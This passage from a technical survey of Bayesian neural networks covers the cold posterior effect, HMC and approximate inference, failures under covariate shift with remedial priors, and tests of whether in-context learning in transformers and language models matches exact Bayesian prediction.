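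In other networks, the uncertainty extends to the predictions. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, Fisher and Marzouk (2025) restricted the inner layers to a finite list of settings, 200,000 random ones in most experiments, so that they could compute the posterior predictive exactly. They often found several settings that explained the training data about equally well but made clearly different predictions at a new input. When they constructed settings with identical training error and increased the number of inputs, the width and the amount of data in proportion, the spread of the predictions did not shrink. This restricted prior may not represent ordinary networks, but the result suggests that when a class grows along with its data, misspecification can be replaced by persistent uncertainty in the predictions.

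### Whether real targets are simple

A preference for simple functions helps only if the target function is simple in the same sense. No learner beats any other on unseen inputs when performance is averaged over all possible target functions, so the premise that targets are simple is a claim about the world. In the Boolean experiments of Mingard and colleagues, networks with strong and weak preferences for simplicity both did poorly on very complex targets. With the ordinary initialization, the function that training found most often was typically simpler than the target, so a network can fail because its preference for simplicity is too strong as well as because it is too weak.

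The marginal likelihood offers a way to measure whether a target suits a network. If P(S) is the probability that a random network labels all m training examples correctly, a standard bound puts the error rate of functions drawn from the posterior, roughly, at or below

−ln P(S) / m.

If one random network in 10^500 fits a given set of 10,000 binary labels, the bound is about 11.5%. For a typical random labelling, P(S) is at most about 2^−10,000, and the bound is no better than 69%, which is worse than guessing. A tiny P(S) can still represent a strong preference for the data because there are so many other possible labellings.

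The main support for the premise is that networks generalize at all on photographs, text and speech, and that Wilson and Izmailov found the marginal likelihood to be higher for real labels than for noisy ones. In 2020 experiments on MNIST, Mingard and colleagues also found that the functions with the lowest test error tended to be the simplest and the most probable under the posterior. The premise would be less plausible if real labels had a marginal likelihood close to that of random ones, or if weakening a network's bias towards simplicity did not change its accuracy on real data.

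Success on one kind of data doesn't guarantee success on another, because which functions are simple for a network depends on its architecture. Photographs are simpler for an image network with built-in translation structure than for a plain fully connected network. A function can also be hard to learn even if a short program computes it. For example, checking whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones takes one line of code, but gradient descent has great difficulty learning to do this for long strings.

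For language models, the closest thing to a measured prior probability is an estimate by Scherlis and Belrose. They estimated the probability that random initial weights would give a network whose predictions are within 0.01 nats, on average, of those of Pythia 31M, a trained language model with about 31 million weights. They put it at one in 10^360,000,000, which corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits. Storing the weights at 32 bits each would take fewer bits, so the trained model is not simple under this prior. The true number of bits is probably lower, because their method tends to underestimate this probability and counts only the weight settings around one solution.

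Even 1.2 billion bits may be a small loss when spread over enough data. A Bayesian learner with this prior would lose at most that much in total, relative to a model about as good as Pythia. Over a billion tokens, that is 1.2 bits per token, which is large, but over 300 billion tokens it is 0.004 bits per token. A learner with enough data can therefore learn a hypothesis with an extremely small prior weight. But this is the prior weight of the trained model, and nobody knows how far that model is from the process that produces human text.

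## How carefully computed neural network posteriors behave

Training is at best a rough way of sampling from a posterior, so when a trained network predicts badly, the cause may be the approximation rather than the model. Some researchers have therefore computed the posteriors of real networks as accurately as they could. They mainly test whether the posterior predicts best at temperature one, as it should on average if the model class, prior and likelihood are right and the inference is exact.

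### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, ran this test on ResNet-20, an image network, with CIFAR-10 photographs, and on a text network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Their sampling method resembles ordinary training. At each step it computes the gradient on a small batch of data, adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, and adds random noise whose size depends on the temperature. With small enough steps, the time the weights spend in each region eventually becomes proportional to its posterior probability. Averaging the predictions of networks saved along the way approximates the posterior predictive.

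At temperature one, the Bayesian average of the networks' predictions was right for 88.2% of the test photographs, compared with 92.2% for a single network trained by SGD. The average's accuracy rose considerably at temperatures below 0.1, and it beat the single network even at 0.0001, which amounts to counting every photograph ten thousand times. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues named this improvement at low temperatures the cold posterior effect. They also found that several earlier groups had been cooling their posteriors, one of them because of a programming mistake.

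Wenzel and colleagues tested their sampler on artificial data generated by small networks with weights drawn from the prior, so nothing was misspecified. On these data, temperature one gave the best predictions, as the theory requires, and the sampler agreed closely with a slower, more exact method. On the real tasks, they estimated that drawing infinitely many samples would not meaningfully improve the results at temperature one. They concluded that their inference was accurate enough and that the prior was probably part of the problem.

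### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

The slower method is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). It treats the network's weights as the position of a particle on a landscape that is low where the posterior density is high. It gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion in many small steps using the gradient on the whole dataset, and then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for numerical error. If HMC runs for long enough, its samples come from the true posterior.

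In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on versions of the same two networks, using 512 specialized processors. On CIFAR-10, each sample took about 70,000 passes through the training data, and the whole run took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training. They did not use data augmentation, the standard practice of randomly flipping and shifting the training images.

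The cold posterior effect largely vanished. At temperature one, the HMC average got 89.6% of the test photographs right, compared with 88.5% for an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks and 83.4% for a single network. On the film reviews, temperature one gave the best accuracy and log loss of the temperatures tested, which ranged from 0.03 to 10. The effect also disappeared when Wenzel and colleagues' own code was rerun on the photographs without augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues had already reported a similar result in an appendix. Without augmentation or batch normalization (which makes a network's output for one image depend on the others in its batch), their best cold posterior scored 87.8%, compared with 87.1% at temperature one, and the log losses were about equal.

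Augmentation cannot explain the disagreement about the film reviews, because Wenzel and colleagues did not augment the text. The disagreement could come from the samplers or the priors, both of which differed between the two studies. Wenzel and colleagues gave each weight a prior variance of 1, while Izmailov and colleagues tuned the variance and chose 1/40.

HMC is also guaranteed to sample from the exact posterior only in the limit of infinitely many steps. Izmailov and colleagues found that independent runs gave much the same predictions for most test inputs, although the distributions of some weights clearly differed between runs. This agreement is good evidence that the predictions had converged, but no such check can rule out a large region of the posterior that every run missed.

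### Label noise, curation and augmentation

One explanation for the effect is that the usual model of classification allows for too much label noise. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a learner that starts with a flat prior over the class probabilities for an image and then sees its label once. With C classes, the learner gives that label a probability of 2/(C + 1), which is 2/3 for two classes but only about 2% for 100. If the learner counts the label 100 times, as it would at a temperature of 0.01, the probability in the 100-class case rises to 50.5%. A real network's prior isn't flat, but the example shows how a posterior can give too little probability to labels that are almost certainly right, like those in CIFAR-10.

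Laurence Aitchison proposed a related explanation in 2020, which Kapoor and colleagues summarize. People who assemble datasets often discard images with disputed labels. If H people label an image independently, and each chooses "cat" with probability p, they all choose "cat" with probability p^H. If the dataset keeps only images with unanimous labels, the likelihood of each label should therefore be p^H, and using p undercounts the evidence. A temperature of 1/H corrects for this. Aitchison also found that cooling helped less when the labels were noisy, as we would expect if curation were a cause. But if curation were the only cause, a best temperature of 0.001 would require a thousand labellers per image, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

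Augmentation can also make a posterior too uncertain. Suppose an image has K augmented versions and the sampler picks one at random each time it uses the image. On average, this affects the weights as if the dataset contained every version, each with its likelihood raised to the power 1/K. With ten versions, each counts as a tenth of an observation. If the network's outputs on the ten versions were unrelated, this would amount to fitting the original image at a temperature of 10, and lowering the temperature to 1/10 would undo it. If the versions were identical, they would already add up to one full observation, and the same cooling would count the image ten times. Real augmentations fall between these two cases.

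This explanation is incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues report that Nabarro and colleagues wrote down a valid likelihood for augmented data, which averages the network's predictions over all versions of an image, and still found a cold posterior effect. They found none without augmentation. Label noise alone doesn't explain the effect either, since CIFAR-10's labels are equally clean with and without augmentation, but the effect is large only with it. Perhaps the usual model overestimates the uncertainty in the labels only slightly, and augmentation makes this much worse.

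An experiment by Kapoor and colleagues supports a combined account. They trained a larger image network on CIFAR-10 with augmentation and found that the ordinary posterior did best at a temperature of about 0.001. They then changed the model to favour networks that are confident about each training image, whichever class they choose. This "noisy Dirichlet" model did about equally well at every temperature they tried, including a temperature of one.

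### The Gaussian prior

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the cold posterior effect came from the prior, because the functions it produces looked unsuitable. When they drew ResNet-20's weights from this prior, which is normal and independent for each weight with variance 1, a typical draw assigned nearly all CIFAR-10 photographs to the same few classes. They also found that the best temperature fell as networks became deeper or wider, which suggests that the prior becomes less suitable as the number of weights grows. But when they varied the prior's variance on CIFAR-10, the effect remained at every value they tried.

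Izmailov and colleagues found little sign of a bad prior. On the film reviews, accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians, and 86.9% with a logistic prior, which makes large weights more common. The architecture and the distribution of individual weights together determine the prior over functions, and they think the architecture matters much more. Vincent Fortuin and colleagues found that priors with heavier tails could improve predictions and weaken the cold posterior effect. However, according to Kapoor and colleagues, the effect in Fortuin's fully connected networks was only about a quarter of a percentage point on Fashion-MNIST to begin with, and heavier tails did not remove it from convolutional networks trained with augmentation.

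### Crude inference

HMC takes too much computation for most people who use Bayesian neural networks. They rely on less demanding methods, some of which introduce a cold posterior effect of their own. One of the most common is mean-field variational inference, which approximates the posterior by giving each weight an independent normal distribution.

The mean-field approximation can make predictions too uncertain, as a small example shows. Suppose a prediction is the sum of two weights, each with a prior variance of 1, and the data measure that sum with a noise variance of 0.01. In the exact posterior, the sum has a variance of about 0.01, but each weight has a variance of about 0.5, because raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the sum unchanged. The mean-field method cannot represent this correlation. Its closest approximation gives each weight a variance of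 about 0.01, so the sum has a variance of about 0.02, twice the exact value. With ten weights, the variance of the sum would be about ten times too large. Cooling to a temperature of 1/2 corrects the variance of the sum almost exactly in the two-weight case, even though the model class, prior and likelihood were all correct.

*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compares seven approximate methods on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with four priors (Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t) at temperatures from 1 down to 10^−7. Data augmentation was left out to avoid confounding the results.

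The method mattered much more than the prior. For a given method and dataset, the accuracy curves for the four priors were nearly identical, even though a Cauchy prior makes very large weights far more common than a Gaussian does. The two mean-field methods had a pronounced cold posterior effect and were the least accurate even at their best temperatures. The Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around a single trained network, gave mixed results. The other four methods train a group of networks together while pushing either their weights or their predictions apart. Temperature made little difference when the weights were pushed apart and somewhat more when the predictions were.

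Cheng and colleagues don't conclude that priors are unimportant. They kept each prior's scale and other settings fixed, had a small tuning budget, and did not test priors designed for a particular architecture. Their comparison included no method as exact as HMC, so it shows that crude inference can produce the effect, but not how much would remain without it. The effect can also occur when inference is exact. Kapoor and colleagues cite work by Ben Adlam and colleagues, who found it when a Gaussian process regression model, whose posterior has an exact formula, assumed the wrong amount of noise.

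### Which explanations count as misspecification

Two of these explanations each involve a false assumption about how the data arose, which is a form of misspecification. One assumption is that a curated dataset is a random sample of labelled images, and the other is that ten versions of one photograph are ten independent fractional observations. The network may still be able to express the right function in both cases.

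Assuming too much label noise is better described as a problem with how the prior weights hypotheses. A network can give a label a probability arbitrarily close to one, so its class contains confident hypotheses, but the posterior gives them too little weight. Kapoor and colleagues make the same point mathematically by showing that their noisy Dirichlet model is equivalent to the standard likelihood with a different prior. A poor Gaussian prior is the same kind of problem. Crude inference is a computational error, and it can occur even in a perfectly specified model.

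None of the leading explanations, then, is that the truth lies outside the class of functions. But even if a temperature of one worked best, the truth could still lie outside the class, because different faults can offset each other. Grünwald and van Ommen's misspecified curves needed a warmer posterior, whereas a model that assumes too much label noise needs a colder one.

### Corrupted images

The HMC study also tested its networks on CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images that Hendrycks and Dietterich corrupted with noise, blur, fog and other effects at five strengths. The table gives accuracy on clean images, average accuracy over 16 kinds of corruption, and how often each method chose the same label as HMC on clean images. For HMC, the last column compares one run with the other two.

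| Method | Clean (%) | Corrupted (%) | Agreement with HMC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 70.9 | 94.0 |
| Single trained network | 83.4 | 71.0 | 85.5 |
| Ensemble of 50 trained networks | 88.5 | 77.0 | 91.5 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5 | 75.4 | 88.8 |
| Noisy-gradient sampling | 89.3 | 78.8 | 91.5 |

The most accurate posterior gave the best predictions on clean images, but on corrupted ones it lost its entire advantage over a single network and did worse than every approximation that needed less compute. Its results on some corruptions were much worse than its average across them. On the strongest pixelation, which replaces blocks of the image with single colours, the Bayesian average scored 44% and a single trained network 69%, although the Bayesian average had been more than 5 points better on clean images.

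To find the cause, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, reproduced the problem in smaller networks trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. With a fully connected network, HMC and a single trained network were about equally accurate on clean digits, at 98.2% and 98.5%. When they added random noise to the images, HMC's accuracy fell to 43.2% and the single network's to 70.6%. When they brightened the images, the figures were 22.3% and 50.6%.

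### Pixels that are always black

In MNIST, many pixels near the border are black in every training image. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the brightness x_i of every pixel by a weight w_i, adds the results together with a constant b, and applies a function φ:

z = φ(x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + … + b).

Suppose that pixel k is black, with brightness zero, in every training image. The term x_k w_k is then always zero, so the probability that the network gives to the training labels doesn't depend on w_k. If the prior treats w_k as independent of the other weights, Bayes' rule gives

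p(w_k, other weights | data) ∝ p(data | other weights) · p(other weights) · p(w_k).

The only factor that involves w_k is its prior, so its posterior is the same as its prior, however many digits the network is trained on.

This does no harm while the pixel stays black. But suppose a corruption raises the brightness of 100 such pixels to 1, and their weights have a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the value used for the MNIST networks. Each hidden unit then receives an extra random input, different for each posterior sample, with a standard deviation of 1.

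These random inputs are positive as often as negative, so averaging over samples would cancel them if the network were linear in its weights. They don't cancel when the units compute max(0, z), because the average of max(0, u) is about 0.4 for a standard normal u. Random inputs that average to zero therefore still change what the next layer receives.

Ordinary training avoids the problem because it approximately finds the single setting of the weights with the highest posterior density, which for w_k is zero, the peak of the prior. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, shrinks the unused weights towards zero. Without it, they would stay at their initial values, which are usually small. When Izmailov and colleagues trained networks from larger initial weights without the penalty, the networks performed worse under most corruptions. Ensemble members benefit from ordinary training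 in the same way, which helps explain why ensembles do so well on corrupted images.

The argument extends beyond black pixels. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness, the data constrain only the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution. In general, the data do not constrain any combination of first-layer weights that corresponds to a direction in which the training images never vary. A convolutional network applies the same small filter all over the image, so the relevant directions are those in which small patches of the images never vary.

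Izmailov and colleagues tested this by adding noise to MNIST images only in the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. The noise hardly affected the single network but made the Bayesian average much worse. With noise in the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two did about equally well. These tests used small networks and artificial noise, so it is only a reasonable inference that the same mechanism caused ResNet-20 to fail on pixelated photographs.

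Very small training sets leave many more directions in weight space unconstrained, and the Bayesian average then does worse than a single network even on clean images. With 50 training digits, HMC scored 53.4% and the single network 66.4%. With 1,000 digits, they scored 90.3% and 90.2%. More digits of the same kind close this gap, but they cannot determine the weights of pixels that are always black.

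### A robust solution in the class

The single trained network and the Bayesian average use the same architecture, so the model class contains a function that classifies the corrupted images much more accurately than the average does. Izmailov and colleagues use this to distinguish their result from the usual failures under misspecification, in which the posterior concentrates on a wrong hypothesis. Here the posterior did not concentrate at all in some directions, because the training data did not fully determine the predictions on corrupted images.

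The prior then determined those predictions, and it was a poor prior for this problem. People know that specks at the edge of a picture don't turn a 3 into an 8, but the prior gave little weight to functions that reflect this, even though they were in the model class. If digit labels really came from networks with randomly weighted border pixels, being unsure about images with bright borders would be correct and would minimize expected log loss.

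The result also limits what comparisons between training and posterior sampling can show. Mingard and colleagues found that SGD and an approximate posterior chose similar labels for test images from the same dataset as the training images. The two can still differ greatly on corrupted images, because weights that ordinary training keeps small are random in the posterior.

### Replacement priors

Laplace and Student-t priors on each weight helped with some corruptions, but Bayesian networks that used them still did badly on noisy, bright and foggy digits. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that the choice among such priors makes little difference, since an unconstrained weight is random under any of them.

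Izmailov and colleagues instead designed a prior, called EmpCov, that takes account of how the training images vary. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the input pixels, the first-layer weights have a normal prior with covariance

αΣ + εI,

where α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. In a direction where the training images never vary, Σ contributes nothing, so the prior variance is only ε and the weights stay close to zero. EmpCov uses the training images but not their labels. It improved a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10 under most corruptions, often to about the level of an ensemble. For a convolutional network on noisy MNIST digits, it raised accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3%.

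The first prior hardly helped that network with brightness or fog, which have a different effect. Adding a constant c to every pixel changes a filter's output by c times the sum of the filter's weights. The output of a filter with weights 1, −2 and 1 stays the same, while that of a filter with weights 1, 1 and 1 changes by 3c. A second prior, SumFilter, therefore favours filters whose weights sum to nearly zero. It greatly improved accuracy on bright and foggy digits but did not help with added noise.

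Each of these priors encodes knowledge about one kind of shift, and that knowledge can be wrong for another. Izmailov and colleagues also tested a version of MNIST in which ten pixels reveal the correct label in the training images but not in the test images. These pixels vary a lot across the training images, so EmpCov gives their weights a large prior variance. With a fully connected network, EmpCov scored 87.0%, compared with 90.8% for the ordinary Gaussian prior and 88.7% for a single trained network. With a convolutional network, both priors scored about 64%, compared with 48.6% for a single trained network and 73.0% for an ensemble of trained networks.

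## How closely in-context learning matches Bayesian prediction

The claim that transformers do Bayesian inference within the prompt is easier to test than the claim about training, because an experimenter who generates the training data also chooses the prior. For some simple tasks the posterior predictive has an exact formula, so the experimenter can compare it with the network's probabilities at every position in the prompt. Small transformers trained on these tasks often match it to within a hundredth of a bit. Large language models match it less closely, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

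### Why log loss favours the posterior predictive

Suppose each training sequence comes from a task θ, drawn from a distribution π. The network sees a context c, which consists of some examples and a new input, and gives a probability q(y | c) to each possible output y. Many tasks could have produced the same context. Among all the sequences that begin with c, the next output is y in a fraction

p(y | c) = Σ_θ P(θ | c) · p(y | c, θ)

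of cases, where P(θ | c) is the share of those sequences that came from task θ. By Bayes' rule, this share is the posterior probability of θ for a learner whose prior is π. So p(y | c) is that learner's posterior predictive.

The network's expected log loss on c is the entropy of p, which no prediction can reduce, plus the KL divergence between p and q. Averaging over contexts gives

expected loss = constant + Σ_c P(c) · KL(p(· | c) ‖ q(· | c)).

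The sum is zero only if q equals the posterior predictive in every context with positive probability. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) gives a version of this argument and points out that it holds for any architecture. The argument identifies the best possible predictor but doesn't show that a particular network can express it or that training will find it.

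For example, a network might be trained on sequences of flips from coins whose biases are uniformly distributed. Of the sequences with seven heads in the first ten flips, two thirds continue with another head. A network that learns this frequency makes the same prediction as Laplace's rule, although nobody gave it Bayes' rule or a list of possible coins.

The argument is weaker for rare contexts because each context's term is weighted by P(c). If a context never occurs in training, its term is zero whatever the network predicts there, and very rare contexts are almost as unconstrained. Under these coins, a run of 20 strictly alternating flips that starts with heads has a probability of about one in 3.9 million, so it would appear two or three times in ten million training sequences. For 40 alternating flips, the probability is about one in 5.7 trillion. An exact Bayesian would predict 1/2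 after either run, but training puts almost no constraint on what a network predicts after the longer one.

When the test tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, the in-context problem is realizable by construction. If the network's predictions still differ from the posterior predictive, either no setting of its weights computes it or training did not find one that does.

The Bayesian account of in-context learning goes back to a 2022 paper by Sang Michael Xie and colleagues. They modelled pretraining documents with hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state changes at random from step to step and determines how likely each symbol is. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) summarizes the result as showing that a transformer trained on a mixture of such models learns to infer which one generated the examples in its prompt. Later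 experiments have measured how exact this inference is.

### Small transformers and exact posteriors

Agarwal and colleagues call their test tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels". In one, each sequence uses a new random one-to-one map from 20 symbols to the same 20 symbols. The network receives some input-output pairs and must predict the output for a new input. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 such maps, so the network can't memorize them. After k pairs, the 20 − k unused outputs are equally likely, so the exact predictive entropy is log2(20 − k) bits.

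A second task uses hidden Markov models with five states and five symbols. Each sequence has new transition and symbol probabilities, and a header at the start of the prompt lists them. To predict the next symbol, a Bayesian predictor keeps a probability for each hidden state. At every step, it multiplies each one by the probability that the state produces the observed symbol, rescales the results to sum to one, and uses the transition probabilities to update them for the next step.

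Transformers with about 2.7 million parameters came very close to exact Bayesian prediction on both tasks. Their predictive entropy differed from the exact value by an average of 0.003 bits for the one-to-one maps and 0.000075 bits for the hidden Markov models. Since two different distributions can have the same entropy, Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions and found KL divergences of about 0.0008 and 0.0001 nats. For the hidden Markov models, they also report an average total variation distance of 0.018. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance can be at most about 0.007 given the reported KL divergence, so one of the two figures must be wrong, though both are small. The KL divergence was larger, at 0.034 nats, on a regression task with three unknown weights.

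They then trained other architectures on the same kinds of data. Mamba and the LSTM read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a fixed-size memory. The plain feedforward network receives the whole context as one input. The last task in the table requires a network to read pairs of symbols and then recall the partner of one of them.

| Architecture | One-to-one maps, entropy error (bits) | Hidden Markov models, entropy error (bits) | Recall, accuracy (%) |
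|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100 |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8 |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5 |
| Feedforward | 1.85 | 0.40 | about chance |

With the same prior and the same loss, one architecture therefore matches Bayesian prediction almost exactly and another matches it poorly. Agarwal and colleagues caution that the table shows what standard training achieved, and that better initialization might narrow the gaps. The match also varies among transformers. The transformer in the table has about as many parameters as the one tuned for hidden Markov models, but its error on the hidden Markov task is about 650 times larger.

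Another of their experiments shows that the training loss does little to determine a network's predictions outside the support of the training distribution. The hidden Markov sequences in training had 20 observations. On sequences of 50, the tuned transformer's error rose to 0.029 bits. A variant without attention in its last two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits on 20 observations, but 0.56 bits on 30 and 1.79 bits on 50, where the largest possible entropy is 2.32 bits. Both networks were almost perfectly Bayesian at the trained length, but only the tuned transformer had learned a computation that still works on longer sequences.

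### A choice between rotations and arbitrary maps

The one-to-one maps all belong to one class. Dalal and colleagues also tested whether a transformer can infer which of two classes a function belongs to. They numbered 16 symbols from 0 to 15. Half the sequences used a rotation, which adds the same number to every input and wraps around after 15, and the other half used an arbitrary one-to-one map.

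Suppose the prompt shows 3 → 7, 10 → 14 and 5 → 9. Only one of the 16 equally likely rotations, the one that adds 4, fits all three pairs, so the probability of these outputs under the rotation class is 1/16. Under an arbitrary map, the three outputs have probabilities of 1/16, 1/15 and 1/14 in turn, which multiply to 1/3,360. With equal priors, the odds on a rotation are 3,360/16, or 210 to one, and its posterior probability is 210/211, about 0.995. The first pair doesn't affect the odds, because both classes give it a probability of 1/16.

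If the next input is 8, the posterior predictive gives about 0.996 to the output 12, 0.0004 to each of the other 12 unused outputs, and zero to the three outputs already used. The Bayesian predictor therefore rules out any function that repeats an output. Doubling, for example, sends both 0 and 8 to 0 once the numbers wrap around. After seeing 0 → 0, the predictor gives the correct answer for 8 zero probability, so its log loss is infinite. Once both pairs are in the prompt, no hypothesis fits, and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. No such prompt can occur in training, so the loss does not constrain what a network does with it.

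Multiplication by 5 is a milder case. It is one-to-one on these symbols, so it is one of the arbitrary maps and has a prior weight of 1/(2 × 16!), or about 2^−45. The problem is therefore realizable, but the Bayesian predictor treats the function like any other arbitrary map. It loses about 45 bits over the 16 outputs, the most that the function's prior weight allows.

A transformer with 2.8 million parameters learned to choose between rotations and arbitrary maps fairly well, with an average entropy error of 0.12 bits. The error fell to 0.008 bits at 25 million parameters and to 0.005 bits at 152 million.

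### When symbols change their meaning

Dalal and colleagues then replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols and reassigned them in every sequence. A header listed the symbols in their cyclic order, so the prompt still contained all the information a Bayesian predictor needs. The small transformer's error rose to 1.28 bits. Larger transformers did little better, and the largest, with 316 million parameters, had an error of 1.17 bits. Training a 25-million-parameter network more than three times as long made no difference.

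The error was only 0.009 bits when each symbol kept the same meaning across all sequences, so arbitrary symbols alone were not the obstacle. The header was also readable, since a transformer trained only to translate symbols into numbers using the header was 100% accurate. But a transformer that had to translate a symbol, add a number and translate back was only 18.6% accurate, where chance is 6.25%. Dalal and colleagues conclude that training failed to connect the two steps.

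The failed networks still ruled out outputs that had already appeared. A Bayesian predictor that considered only arbitrary one-to-one maps would do the same, and its average entropy error on this mixture would be about 1.3 bits, close to the networks' measured error. So the networks behaved roughly as though rotations had no prior weight, although half of their training sequences were rotations. The hypothesis class a network uses in context can evidently be smaller than the support of its pretraining distribution.

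Relabelling the symbols did no harm when the pattern required no arithmetic. In one test, the special class consisted of maps that pair up the symbols, so that a → b implies b → a. A network can detect this by checking whether the current input appeared earlier as an output, and the error with relabelled symbols was 0.009 bits. The transformers failed on functions that multiply by one number and add another, even when the symbols were ordinary numbers, with an error of 1.11 bits at 2.8 million parameters and 1.12 bits at 25 million. Dalal and colleagues did not try the gradual training schedule that had sped up learning on rotations on these functions, so this may be a limit of ordinary training rather than of transformers.

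### Error from the network and error from too few examples

Even a perfect Bayesian makes errors when the prompt contains few examples. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, separate these errors from the network's own. If f is the true value, M the network's prediction and B the Bayesian prediction (the average of f over the posterior), then

expected (f − M)² = expected (M − B)² + expected Var(f | prompt).

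The first term on the right is the Bayes gap and the second is the posterior variance. Suppose a network estimates a coin's bias as 0.70 after seven heads in ten flips, while Laplace's rule gives 0.667. The Bayes gap is 0.0011 and the posterior variance is 0.0171, so perfect training would remove only about 6% of the expected squared error. Reducing the rest would require more flips in the prompt.

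This split relies on realizability. Expanding the square also produces a cross term, 2(f − B)(B − M), which averages to zero because the true values follow the posterior. If the tasks came from a different distribution, its average could be negative, and a network that departs from B could then have a lower error than B.

Wakayama and Suzuki prove an upper bound on the Bayes gap for a simplified transformer that averages over the examples, ignoring their order. The bound shrinks as the network gets more features, provided that the number and length of the training prompts also grow. When the training data mix several types of task, uncertainty about the type falls exponentially with the number of examples, as long as each example favours the true type by some minimum amount on average. In their experiments, an ordinary transformer trained on a mixture of linear and nonlinear regression closely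 matched the exact Bayesian prediction for the mixture. After a few examples, it was nearly as accurate as a Bayesian predictor given the type in advance.

They also bound the effect of a covariate shift between training and test prompts. The posterior variance depends on the new inputs but not on the predictor, so any extra error from having trained on other inputs is in the Bayes gap. That gap changes by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions of prompts, which is the smallest average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The constant depends on how steeply the predictions of the network and of the Bayesian predictor can change between similar prompts, so the bound guarantees little for a network whose predictions can change very steeply.

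### Language models on the same tasks

Dalal and colleagues also gave their pairing task to five general-purpose language models from 2024 and 2025. They told each model that a function was one-to-one, listed some of its values and asked for another. All five models' predictions became more certain as evidence accumulated, but their entropy errors ranged from 0.55 to 1.07 bits. GPT-4o's error of 0.60 bits was about 55 times that of the small transformer trained on the task.

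Dalal and colleagues warn that the small transformer and the language models were not tested under the same conditions. The small transformer was tested on its own training distribution, and they could read its full output distribution. For the language models they had only the five most likely tokens or a sample of 20 answers. The exact posterior also assumes that half of all functions pair up their symbols, which the prompt does not mention. After five observations that include two confirmed pairs, the evidence favours pairing by 244 to one. A Bayesian with a prior of 1/2 would then be 99.6% sure of pairing, but one with a prior of 1/1,000 would be only 20% sure. A large error could therefore come from a different prior, inexact inference or both.

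### The martingale tests

Falck and colleagues tested language models without needing to know their priors. They used the martingale property, which requires that a model's own samples not shift its predictions on average. They tested Llama 2, Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. In a typical test, the prompt contained 50 flips of a coin that landed heads 30, 50 or 70% of the time, and the model generated many continuations of 25 or 100 flips. They checked whether the average outcome drifted over a continuation, and whether each outcome was related as closely to later outcomes as to the next one. They compared both statistics with the range that an exact Bayesian predictor would produce by chance.

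Most models stayed within that range on the short continuations, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent on the long ones. When the prompt contained 100 draws from a normal distribution, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, even on continuations of only 50 numbers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. In another coin test, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly with more data than a Bayesian's would. Falck and colleagues concluded that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian.

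The failures on short continuations are stronger evidence than those on long ones because, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge, small lapses accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of departing from Bayesian prediction at each step will do so at least once in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step continuations.

The tests also reject something narrower than Bayesian inference in general. A language model defines a single probability distribution over whole sequences, and sampling from it can't break the rules of probability. The martingale property is an extra requirement that suits exchangeable data, but human text is full of lists that trend, alternate or change subject. A Bayesian with a prior learned from text might well give some weight to such patterns, and its forecasts could then drift. Training on text doesn't favour exchangeability unless the text itself is exchangeable.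 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also trained further to follow instructions, and the log-loss argument does not apply to that training.

This defence is little help, however, to someone who uses a language model to fill in missing patients in a drug trial. The patients are exchangeable by design, so a model whose forecasts drift rests on a wrong assumption about how the data arise.

### The cost of order effects in bits

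If a model treats examples as exchangeable, their order cannot affect its predictions, but in practice it often does. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that this rules out exact Bayesian prediction. They argue that the more useful question is how much log loss it costs. If b is the Bayesian prediction, q_g the model's prediction when the examples come in order g, and q̄ the average of q_g over orders, then

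average over g of KL(b ‖ q_g) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J,

where J, which is never negative, is the cost of using one arbitrary order. Suppose the Bayesian prediction for heads is 0.5 and a model gives 0.6 with the examples in one order and 0.4 with the order reversed. The average of the two is exactly right, so the first term is zero, and J is 0.029 bits. Over 1,000 such predictions the model would lose 29 bits.

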